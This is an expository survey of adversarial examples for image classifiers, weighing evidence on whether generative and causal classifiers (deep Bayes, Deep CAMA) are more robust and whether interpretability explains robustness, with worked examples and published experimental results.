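# Causal and generative classifiers as a defence against adversarial examples, and the evidence linking interpretability to robustness

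## Adversarial examples, two kinds of classifier, and counterfactual explanations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would not. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a panda, and a neural network then classified it as a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). Surveys such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint the picture.

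Of the many defences researchers have proposed, the most common is to train the network on adversarial examples. A less common one uses a classifier that learns how each class produces its images, rather than where the boundaries between classes run, and picks the class that best accounts for a given image. Some versions use a causal graph (a diagram of which quantities produce which others) that includes the attacker's change as one of the causes of the image. Advocates of this approach also hold that such classifiers are more interpretable, meaning that a person can better understand why they give their outputs, and that this helps explain why they resist attack.

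### Attacks and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r the label l, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. The networks were much less sensitive to random noise. They correctly classified about half of the handwritten digits when noise made them hardly readable to people, but none after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large. Other networks, including some trained on different images, also misclassified many of the adversarial examples.

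Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation of how such small changes can matter. A single unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. Each input moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with the number of inputs, which is large for images.

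Most of the experiments on generative classifiers use one or more of four image sets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, and CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and is harder to classify than CIFAR-10.

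To say how small a change is, one needs a norm, that is, a way of measuring the size of the difference δ between the altered image and the original. Two are usual:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ| over all pixel values i

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the ordinary Euclidean length

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), ε is 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for both CIFAR datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to about 3% of that range.

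The same ε allows a much larger change in L∞ than in L2, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With ε = 0.1 in L∞, an attacker may change every pixel by a tenth of the full range, which gives an L2 length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. With ε = 0.1 in L2, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each pixel by only about 0.0036, less than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image.

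The strength of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients that show how each pixel affects the classifier's loss L, which training minimizes. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and must query the model or use adversarial examples made for another model. White-box attacks are the harder test of a defence, and nearly all the claims about generative classifiers concern them.

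The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda. It takes one step, of the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss for the correct label y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's weights and ∇ₓ for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

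xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π brings it back. For L∞, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For L2, the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and Π shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that. Attackers often start PGD from a random point within the budget and may repeat it from several such points.

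A single FGSM step can make an undefended network misclassify most images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), an undefended MNIST classifier correctly labelled 99.2% of unaltered test images (its clean accuracy), but only 6.4% of those altered with FGSM.

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every possible change, so researchers run an attack and report the share of images still classified correctly as the robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower it. It can be much too high if PGD uses a badly chosen step size, or if there is gradient masking, where the gradients don't help the attack find adversarial examples that exist.

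*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a black-box attack that needs no gradients. AutoAttack became a standard test, and the one RobustBench uses, because it requires no tuning and gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but two of more than 50 published models. In 13 cases, the accuracy was lower by more than ten percentage points.

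Adversarial training is the defence against which people usually measure the others. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, in practice PGD, and the outer part is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. This makes a network more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training, and its accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 0.0%, and an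 adversarially trained network's fell from 90.8% to 70.4%. Adversarial training is also slow, since every batch of training images needs its own attack. Some advocates of generative classifiers say they have a defence that needs no adversarial training and loses no clean accuracy, which would be a real advance.

### Two kinds of classifier

A discriminative classifier, such as an ordinary image network, models p(y|x), the probability of the label y given the image x. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and turns the scores s into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class c the probability exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). Training only requires the network to separate the classes, so it can learn to tell frogs from aeroplanes without representing what a frog looks like.

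A generative classifier models p(x|y), the probability of the image given the label, together with p(y), the frequency of each class. To classify, it works backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(y_c|x) = p(x|y_c) p(y_c) / p(x) = p(x, y_c) / Σₖ p(x, yₖ)

Any probability equals the exponential of its own logarithm, so the last expression is a softmax:

p(y_c|x) = softmax over classes of log p(x, y_c)

Suppose an image's log-probability is −100 under "cat" and −103 under "dog". The softmax gives about 95% for cat and 5% for dog. Because it depends only on the difference between the two values, it would give the same result for −1000 and −1003, even though the image would be vastly less probable under both classes.

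Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, noted two consequences of this form. Existing attacks apply to it directly, because its output is a softmax like any other. Each logit is now the log-probability of the image together with a label, so one can also look at the logits' absolute level and reject an input that is improbable under the model.

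The difficulty is modelling p(x|y). Perhaps the best-known generative classifier, naive Bayes, treats pixels as independent given the class. This assumption is wrong for images, where neighbouring pixels nearly always resemble each other.

### Latent variables and the variational autoencoder

A better model adds latent variables: unobserved quantities z, such as the slant of a digit or the lighting in a photograph, that help to produce the image along with its class. If z and y are independent, the joint probability is

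p(x, y, z) = p(x|y, z) p(z) p(y)

and p(x, y) is the integral of this over every possible z. For a neural network that integral has no workable solution, since it would mean trying every slant and every lighting at once.

The variational autoencoder gets round this with two networks. The decoder, p(x|y, z), takes a label and a value of z and returns a distribution over images. The encoder, q(z|x, y), goes the other way: it takes an image and a label and returns a distribution, usually Gaussian, over the values of z that are likely to have produced that image. One can then multiply and divide by q inside the integral, which turns it into an average over the encoder's distribution:

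log p(x, y) = log ∫ q(z|x, y) · [ p(x, y, z) / q(z|x, y) ] dz

= log E_q [ p(x, y, z) / q(z|x, y) ]

≥ E_q [ log ( p(x, y, z) / q(z|x, y) ) ]

E_q denotes that average. The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The final line is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which one can estimate by drawing a few values of z from the encoder. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same derivation with one more latent variable, representing the attacker's perturbation.

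Putting the joint probability into the bound shows what training does:

ELBO = E_q [ log p(x|y, z) ] − KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z) ) + log p(y)

The first term is high when the decoder, given the encoder's z, assigns a high probability to the actual image. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior p(z), the distribution of z before any image is observed. Training adjusts both networks to raise the bound. The gap between the bound and the true log p(x, y) is also a divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of z given x and y, and is zero only if these two distributions match.

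The label is unknown at test time, so the classifier tries every class. For each class c, it runs the encoder with y_c as the label, draws K values of z, and averages p(x, y_c, z) / q(z|x, y_c) over them. It then applies a softmax to the logarithms of these averages. Li and colleagues used K = 10. The classifier therefore ranks the classes by estimates of log p(x, y_c), and if the encoder is worse for some classes than for others, the ranking can be wrong even when the generative model is good. Sampling z also makes the output partly random. RobustBench excludes classifiers with random components because randomness makes standard attacks much less effective without necessarily making the classifier more robust.

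### Counterfactual explanations

The argument linking interpretability to robustness uses an idea from a different field, the counterfactual explanation. This is a changed version of the input, usually the nearest one, that would have received a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes these as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect without describing the inside of the model. In the paper's example, an applicant who was refused a loan learns that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000.

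Finding one is a search problem. Given an input x, a model f and a desired output y′, Wachter and colleagues look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures distance. The first term penalises any x′ that misses the desired output and the second any x′ far from the original. In practice one keeps raising λ until the output comes close enough. This has the same shape as the problem Szegedy and colleagues had solved to make adversarial examples, which was to minimise the size of the change plus a penalty for missing the target label. Wachter and colleagues saw the resemblance and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", though others, among them Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, dispute that the two are the same thing.

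The nearest image that changes an ordinary image classifier's label usually looks just like the original, so it is a poor explanation for a person even when it is an excellent attack. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for natural images until researchers could better characterise what a possible image is.

### The two claims

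Advocates of generative classifiers claim that modelling how each class produces its images makes them more robust. Li and colleagues tied this to the "off-manifold" conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the natural images of any class. If the conjecture holds, a good model of those images should give adversarial examples a low probability under the wrong label, and the attack should fail.

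Zhao and colleagues also regard the lack of interpretability as the root cause of adversarial vulnerability. They compared the interpretability and robustness of a few classifiers, in part by treating adversarial examples as counterfactuals, and reported that the more robust classifiers were also more interpretable. From this they inferred that their own model's robustness "stems from its enhanced interpretability". This causal claim needs more support than a correlation between the two.

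## Why modelling each class might resist attack, and when it does not

### The off-manifold argument

Real images make up a tiny part of all possible images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, and almost any random choice of those values looks like static. Li and colleagues assumed that the images of each class lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours).

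The conjecture is that attacks push images off the surface. A 14-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space has 770 directions leading away from it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) argues that adversarial examples are a natural consequence. A classifier learns a boundary that separates points on the surface well but can be wrong for points just off it.

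If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until an ordinary network labels it "dog", a generative classifier should either keep the label "cat" or reject the picture as improbable. This relies on a good model of p(x|y).

The argument supports rejecting an altered image more directly than it supports labelling it correctly. An image that lies off both surfaces is improbable under both classes, which is a reason to reject it, but its label depends only on which class makes it more probable. If probability falls with distance in the same way for both classes, an altered cat image keeps the right label as long as it stays closer to the cat surface than to the dog surface. It will do so when the two surfaces are more than twice the perturbation budget apart.

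### The causal argument

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) considered how an image of a handwritten digit is produced. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention moves the hand, which produces the image. The label is therefore a cause of the image, and a classifier that infers the label from the image predicts a cause from its effect. They called this anticausal prediction.

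They assumed that the mechanism p(x|y) carries no information about p(y), the frequency of each label. If people start writing more 7s, a 7 still looks the same, but p(y|x) changes because an ambiguous stroke is now more likely to be a 7 than a 1. So they recommended modelling p(x|y) first and then applying Bayes' rule, which lets one replace p(y) without relearning p(x|y).

This is a good argument about changes in class frequencies. But an attacker alters the image after the mechanism has produced it, so attacked images no longer follow p(x|y). The argument needs another step to cover attacked images, and two later papers each supply a different one.

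Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, proposed classifying an image by searching for the object that would produce it. They pointed out that a simple process can have a badly behaved inverse. For example, multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. A network that maps images straight to labels is trained to learn such an inverse, and they regarded adversarial examples as one way in which it fails. Given a perfect rendering program and a finite library of objects, one could instead render every object from every angle until the output matches the image. Such a procedure "cannot be fooled", because a rendering of a teapot would never match an image of a cat.

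The guarantee requires an exact and deterministic model, a finite list of causes, and a search that runs to the end. It also covers only wrong labels. An attacker can still stop the system from recognising anything by adding noise that the program cannot produce, because the search then finds no cause and returns no label. A variational autoencoder is far from meeting these conditions. Its encoder proposes latent values from the image in a single pass, which is an anticausal step, and Kilbertus and colleagues attributed the success of an earlier attack on such models to the encoder. Li and colleagues' "deep Bayes" classifiers rely on such an encoder.

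The other approach includes the perturbation as a variable in the model. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that discriminative networks overfit to nuisance factors, which affect the image but do not determine its class, and that attackers exploit this. In their causal graph, an image X has three causes: the label Y, factors M that someone could manipulate artificially, and all other factors Z, such as writing style.

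An attack is then an intervention on M. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, and to leave all the other mechanisms alone. The notation is do(m). Suppose that most of the frogs in a collection were photographed in dim light. Dim light in a picture from that collection is then evidence of a frog, but turning down the lights in front of an aeroplane does not make it more froglike. The intervention cuts the link between label and lighting, so the joint probability splits into separate factors:

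p(x, y, z, m) = p(y) p(z) p(m) p(x|y, z, m)

Zhang and colleagues treat unaltered images as the result of do(m = 0). A valid attack sets M to some other value and leaves Y and Z unchanged, since changing Y would change the true label. The function that turns y, z and m into an image also stays the same, a property known as modularity. A classifier that has learned this function, such as their Deep CAMA, can estimate m from the altered image and allow for it when comparing the labels.

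This defence works only if the learned function is accurate for the values of the manipulation m that an attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that there may be infinitely many interventions and that limited data may leave this part of the model poorly fitted. The effect of m on the image must also be distinguishable from the effect of the class y. This is easy for a digit shifted sideways, but not for every attack.

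### A worked example

A made-up case with simple numbers is useful for checking both arguments. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10. Every pixel value has a mean of +0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are equally common. The classifier knows p(x|y) exactly, so no generative classifier could be better. It compares

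log p(x|A) − log p(x|B) = Σᵢ [ (xᵢ + 0.05)² − (xᵢ − 0.05)² ] / 2 = 0.1 Σᵢ xᵢ

and chooses A if the sum of the pixel values is positive. For an image from class A, this sum has a mean of 3,072 × 0.05 = 153.6 and a standard deviation of √3,072 = 55.4. The mean is 2.77 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time.

Now the attacker subtracts 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, from every pixel of an image from class A. The mean of the sum becomes −153.6, and accuracy falls to about 0.3%. By symmetry, adding 0.1 to every pixel has the same effect on accuracy for class B.

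The off-manifold argument fails here because there is no thin surface to leave. The noise fills all 3,072 dimensions, and the altered images from class A have exactly the distribution of class B, so there is nothing for a detector to find. No other classifier could solve the problem either. With a shift of only 0.05, an attacker can make the two classes identical, and then nothing can beat 50%. (Whether the altered images count as adversarial examples depends on whether a person would still assign them to the original class, which a toy case can't settle.)

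Labels do cause images in this example, and the classifier knows the mechanism perfectly, but this doesn't protect it from the attack. Knowing the mechanism does help when class frequencies change. If class A came to make up 99% of the images, adding log 99 = 4.6 to the score would correct for the change. The attack moves the score by 30.7, from an average of +15.4 to −15.4. Adding a variable M for the shift does not solve the problem, because an image whose pixels average −0.05 fits "class B, no attack" and "class A, shifted by −0.1" equally well. The classifier can only choose between them using the prior p(m), and the attacker controls how often attacks happen.

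The generative form makes no difference here. Converting the score into a probability gives

p(A|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 Σᵢ xᵢ))

which is a logistic regression, a standard discriminative classifier, with a weight of 0.1 on every pixel. A discriminative classifier that learned those weights would be the same function and would fail on the same images.

The result is different for two classes that differ in a single feature, with means of +3 and −3 and the same unit noise. The best classifier is right 99.87% of the time, and after a shift of 0.1 it is still right 99.81% of the time. The class means are about as far apart in Euclidean distance as before (6 instead of 5.5), but the attacker can no longer add up small shifts over thousands of pixels. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, even the 3,072-pixel classifier would keep an accuracy of 98.8%. A generative classifier is robust only if the data, the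 norm and the position of the boundary are favourable.

### When a few latent dimensions help

Real images are more structured than independent pixel noise, and Javanmard and Mehrabi worked out when structure helps. In one of their models, each image starts as a latent vector z with k dimensions, which is Gaussian around a mean of +μ or −μ depending on the class. A matrix W then spreads z over d pixels, x = Wz. They studied the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error on unaltered images, which is what a generative classifier becomes if its densities are exact. Their measure was the boundary risk, the probability that a classifier labels an image correctly but gets it wrong after some change within the budget. They proved that the boundary risk of the Bayes-optimal classifier goes to zero as d grows if

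ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0

Here p is the order of the norm (2 for L2), and σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any latent direction.

If W stretches every latent direction equally and each pixel has unit variance, this factor is √(d/k), where d is the number of pixels and k is the number of latent dimensions. Moving the latent vector by a distance of 1 then moves the image by √(d/k), so an attacker who can change the image by at most ε in L2 norm can shift the latent vector by at most ε/√(d/k). This limit shrinks as the number of pixels per latent dimension grows.

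The L∞ norm is less favourable because the attacker's budget also grows with the number of pixels, so adding pixels does not help. The condition reduces to ε√k being small, so having few latent dimensions does help. In the 3,072-pixel example, where each pixel is its own latent dimension, ε√k is 5.5. For the single feature, it is 0.1, however many pixels carry a copy of that feature.

The result does not extend to every classifier on such data. Javanmard and Mehrabi showed that the boundary risk of a classifier that uses only the first pixel stays above a fixed positive value, whatever the dimensions. The benefit also does not require a generative model, because when x = Wz, an adversarially trained linear classifier with no information about W also reaches a boundary risk of zero under the same condition.

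They also ran an experiment on the digits 0 and 6. To have exact densities, they fitted mixtures of Gaussians to the MNIST images of each digit, with 1, 10 or 100 latent dimensions, and drew 5,000 images from the fitted models. The classifier compared an image's density under the two digits' models. For one image of a 6 from each setting, they raised the L2 budget until the attack succeeded. The attack needed a budget of 22.6 with 1 latent dimension, 11 with 10, and 7 with 100. At a fixed budget of 12, the boundary risk on 1,000 test images fell towards zero as the ratio of pixels to latent dimensions rose.

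These budgets are very large, since the largest possible L2 distance between two MNIST images is 28. But the attacks were generated using a separate neural network trained on the same images, not the gradients of the classifier under test, so a white-box attack might have succeeded with a much smaller budget. The classifier also used the exact distribution of its test images, which nobody knows for photographs. The ratio can't be the only thing that matters either, because by the estimates above it is about 88 for CIFAR-10 and 56 for MNIST, yet CIFAR-10 has proved much harder to defend.

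### Errors that lie on the surface

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives an early counterexample to the conjecture that attacks move inputs off the surface of their class. Its networks learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so the surface of each class is known exactly. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A form of PGD that returns the point to its sphere after every step, and so keeps it in its class, still found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

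They explained this with a theorem that holds for any classifier of the spheres. If it is correct on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. The best way to keep errors far from other points is to gather them into one cap around a pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost that far. In 500 dimensions the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 for one in ten million. A hundred-thousandfold improvement in accuracy little more than doubles the distance.

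A robust classifier for the spheres does exist, however. One that measures a point's distance from the centre and puts the boundary at 1.15 makes no errors on either sphere, and no L2 change below 0.15 can fool it. Gilmer and colleagues reached a perfect solution by training a simpler network of a suitable form on enough data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the same data, which is near-perfect and based on the typical distances between points.

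*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises stronger impossibility results that others have proved under different assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues showed that every classifier has adversarial examples if a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian latent variables. Shafahi and colleagues showed the same even for perfect classifiers, if the probability density of each class stays below a fixed limit. If images lay on a truly thin surface, their density would exceed that limit, because their probability would be concentrated in almost no volume.

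The sphere theorem probably doesn't explain much about photographs or even digits. Gilmer and colleagues found that for an ordinary MNIST network with an error rate of 0.7%, the nearest error was 1.3 away on average. They could construct a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but was about 6.6 away on average, so geometry alone does not force errors to be as close as they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

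### Likelihood and irrelevant detail

The network that failed on the spheres was discriminative, so advocates of generative classifiers could argue that a good density model would have done better. Li and colleagues, who knew of the result, stressed that their classifier and detector share one model, whereas a separate detector may use different features and miss the attack. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, also thought the spheres left the question open. An attack can stay on the true surface and still be detectable if the model gives the altered point a low probability under every class.

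They then proved that a nearly perfect generative model does not guarantee detection. In their counterexample, nearly all of class 0 lies in a shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, and a tiny share λ₁ lies in the ball inside it. Nearly all of class 1 lies much further out, with an even smaller share λ₂ in the ball, so class 0 is the correct label for points in the ball. The model is exact for class 1, but for class 0 it spreads the probability evenly over the ball and the shell.

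In high dimensions that mistake is very small on average, because almost all the volume is in the shell. With Δ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the ball holds about one part in 10¹²⁷ of the volume. If λ₁ is one in a million and λ₂ one in a billion, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between model and truth is below 0.001 in either direction. Yet inside the ball, where there are hardly any data to train on, the model overwhelmingly favours class 1. An attacker can take almost any point of class 0, which makes up nearly half of all the data, and move it inwards by at most Δ to get a confident wrong label. The model gives the new point a higher probability than the old one, so a detector that looks for improbable inputs accepts it.

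Fetaya and colleagues had a second objection, which concerns the training objective. The average negative log-likelihood of images and labels splits into two parts:

E[−log p(x, y)] = E[−log p(x)] + E[−log p(y|x)]

A model that ignores the image and gives all C classes equal probability incurs a loss of log C from the last term, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits for each pixel value, or over 10,000 bits for an image. Classification therefore accounts for very little of the objective, nearly all of which rewards getting texture, background and pose right. Trained on likelihood alone, the model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changes that gave the class more weight raised this to 84.0% but made the likelihoods slightly worse.

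The same imbalance weakens detection. In the 3,072-pixel example, an image's log-probability is on average about 15 lower under the wrong class than under the right one, which is enough to make the label nearly certain. But noise alone makes the log-probability vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 39, so an image paired with the wrong label does not stand out as improbable.

Fetaya and colleagues used flow models, which are generative networks that compute an image's likelihood exactly, and rejected images whose likelihood fell below a threshold. They adapted a gradient-free attack to avoid rejection. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The attack never succeeded on MNIST within an L2 distance of 1.5, but it always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within 0.13. A gradient-based attack designed to evade the same detector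 succeeded on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the defence seem effective.

To find out why the two datasets differed, they blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions. On MNIST, the blends were much less likely than real digits, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the threshold at every proportion. On CIFAR-10, all pairs stayed above it, even though the threshold rejected about a fifth of the real test images, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs.

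They suspected that image detail unrelated to the class was the cause, and tested this by putting CIFAR-10 photographs behind MNIST digits. The digits were as easy to classify as before, with 98% accuracy, but the likelihoods of blended images now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The experiment tested blends, not attacks, but it does separate the difficulty of classifying an image from the difficulty of modelling it. The concern also applies to diffusion classifiers, which use large image generators, insofar as they too rank classes by the estimated likelihood of the whole image.

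## Experiments with fully generative classifiers on small image sets

The case for generative classifiers rests on experiments that began in 2018 with handwritten digits and a few small photographs. That year, Li and colleagues presented deep Bayes classifiers, and *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, by Schott, Rauber and colleagues, introduced analysis by synthesis. Deep CAMA, from Zhang and colleagues, followed in 2020 and shares an author, Yingzhen Li, with deep Bayes. All three methods use variational autoencoders to model the pixels themselves.

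### Seven ways to connect image, label and latent variable

To see how a model's structure affects its robustness, Li and colleagues built seven classifiers from the same three variables: the image x, the label y and a latent variable z. Each classifier splits the joint probability p(x, z, y) differently:

- GFZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z, y)
- GFY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z, y)
- GBZ: p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)
- GBY: p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z)
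- DFX: p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z, x)
- DFZ: p(z) p(x|z) p(y|z, x)
- DBX: p(x) p(z|x) p(y|z)

The first letter, G or D, stands for generative or discriminative. A middle F means "fully connected", so each variable links directly to the other two. A middle B means "bottleneck", so the image and label are connected only through z. The last letter names the variable that comes first in the graph.

All seven classifiers score each class c by averaging p(x, z, y_c) / q(z|x, y_c) over K = 10 values of z sampled from the encoder. This is importance sampling, and dividing by q corrects for the encoder producing some values of z more often than others.

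In DFX and DBX, this calculation takes no account of how plausible the image is. For DFX, each term in the average is

p(x) · [ p(z|x) p(y_c|z, x) / q(z|x, y_c) ]

The factor p(x) is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The four G models instead compare how well each class accounts for the image. DFZ is in between because it models the image, through p(z) p(x|z), but uses a separate network to map the image and z to the label.

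The graphs also matter for the causal argument, in which the label produces the image. GFZ, GFY and GBY all contain a path from y to x. In GBZ, the latent variable produces both the label and the image, so there is no such path. If the causal direction made these classifiers robust, GBZ should have done worst of the four.

### Deep Bayes under attack

On MNIST, the classifiers had 64 latent dimensions, and Li and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy was about 99% for most classifiers and 97.5% for GBZ. For photographs they used CIFAR-binary, which contains only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, with 128 latent dimensions. The generative classifiers had a clean accuracy of 89% to 92% on this set, against 95% to 97% for the others. They attacked only the 1,577 of 2,000 test images that every classifier had labelled correctly, so every classifier started at 100% accuracy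 and the results exclude its ordinary errors.

They compared the seven with a Bayesian neural network, a discriminative network that randomly switches off units and averages the resulting predictions. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used the momentum iterative method (MIM), a variant of PGD in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones. PGD and MIM each took 40 steps of size 0.01. The table gives accuracies under white-box L∞ attacks.

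| Classifier | MNIST, PGD, ε = 0.2 | MNIST, MIM, ε = 0.2 | CIFAR-binary, PGD, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-binary, MIM, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GFZ | 37.7% | 40.4% | 67.7% | 58.1% |
| GFY | 27.4% | 30.1% | 67.9% | 59.5% |
| GBZ | 57.4% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| GBY | 35.9% | 22.9% | 67.3% | 56.5% |
| DFX | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| DFZ | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DBX | 18.3% | 28.7% | 4.2% | 6.1% |
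| Bayesian network | 12.0% | 7.2% | 19.7% | 18.7% |

The gap between the generative classifiers and DFX or DFZ is very large, and model size can't explain it because all the models are built from similar networks. Latent variables alone evidently don't explain it either, because DFX and DFZ have them too. The bottleneck helps the discriminative DBX, which did slightly better than GBZ or GBY under MIM on MNIST.

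GBZ did best on CIFAR-binary, although it is the one generative model in which the label does not produce the image. These results favour modelling the image, but they do not support the idea that the causal direction is what matters. GBZ's lead on MNIST is fragile, since adding momentum to the attack halved GBZ's accuracy.

For L2, Li and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which sets no fixed limit on the size of the change. It minimises that size plus c times a penalty for failing to change the label, so a larger c allows larger changes. With c = 10 on CIFAR-binary, the generative classifiers kept 77% to 89% accuracy and the other classifiers kept 26% to 39%. On MNIST, GBZ kept 81.5% and all the other classifiers kept between 14% and 33%. Many of the successful attacks on generative classifiers produced digits that a person would also find ambiguous, such as a 4 that now looked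 like a 9.

Even with c = 1,000, GBZ classified 66.6% of the digits correctly, which is suspiciously high. An attacker who may change the image that much can redraw a 4 as a 9, so a good search should nearly always succeed, and this one probably got stuck. Li and colleagues themselves described the attack as ineffective against generative classifiers on CIFAR-binary.

As the number of latent dimensions increased from 16 to 128 on MNIST, DBX became less robust, GBY did so to a lesser degree, and GBZ showed no clear trend. This is weakly consistent with Javanmard and Mehrabi's result that having few latent dimensions helps robustness, although their theorem concerns the latent dimensions of the data rather than those of the model.

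### Three rules for rejecting images

A generative classifier can also refuse to label an image. Li and colleagues tested three rules, where F(x) is the label the classifier chose:

- Marginal detection rejects the image if −log p(x) is above a threshold, meaning that the image is improbable under the model as a whole.
- Logit detection rejects it if −log p(x, F(x)) is above a threshold for that label, meaning that the image is improbable as a member of the class.
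- Divergence detection compares the classifier's output probabilities with its average output for training images of the chosen class, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. The measure of difference was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Each threshold was set so that the rule rejected 5% of unaltered training images, and the successful attacks it caught were then counted. At first, the attacker did not know about the detector.

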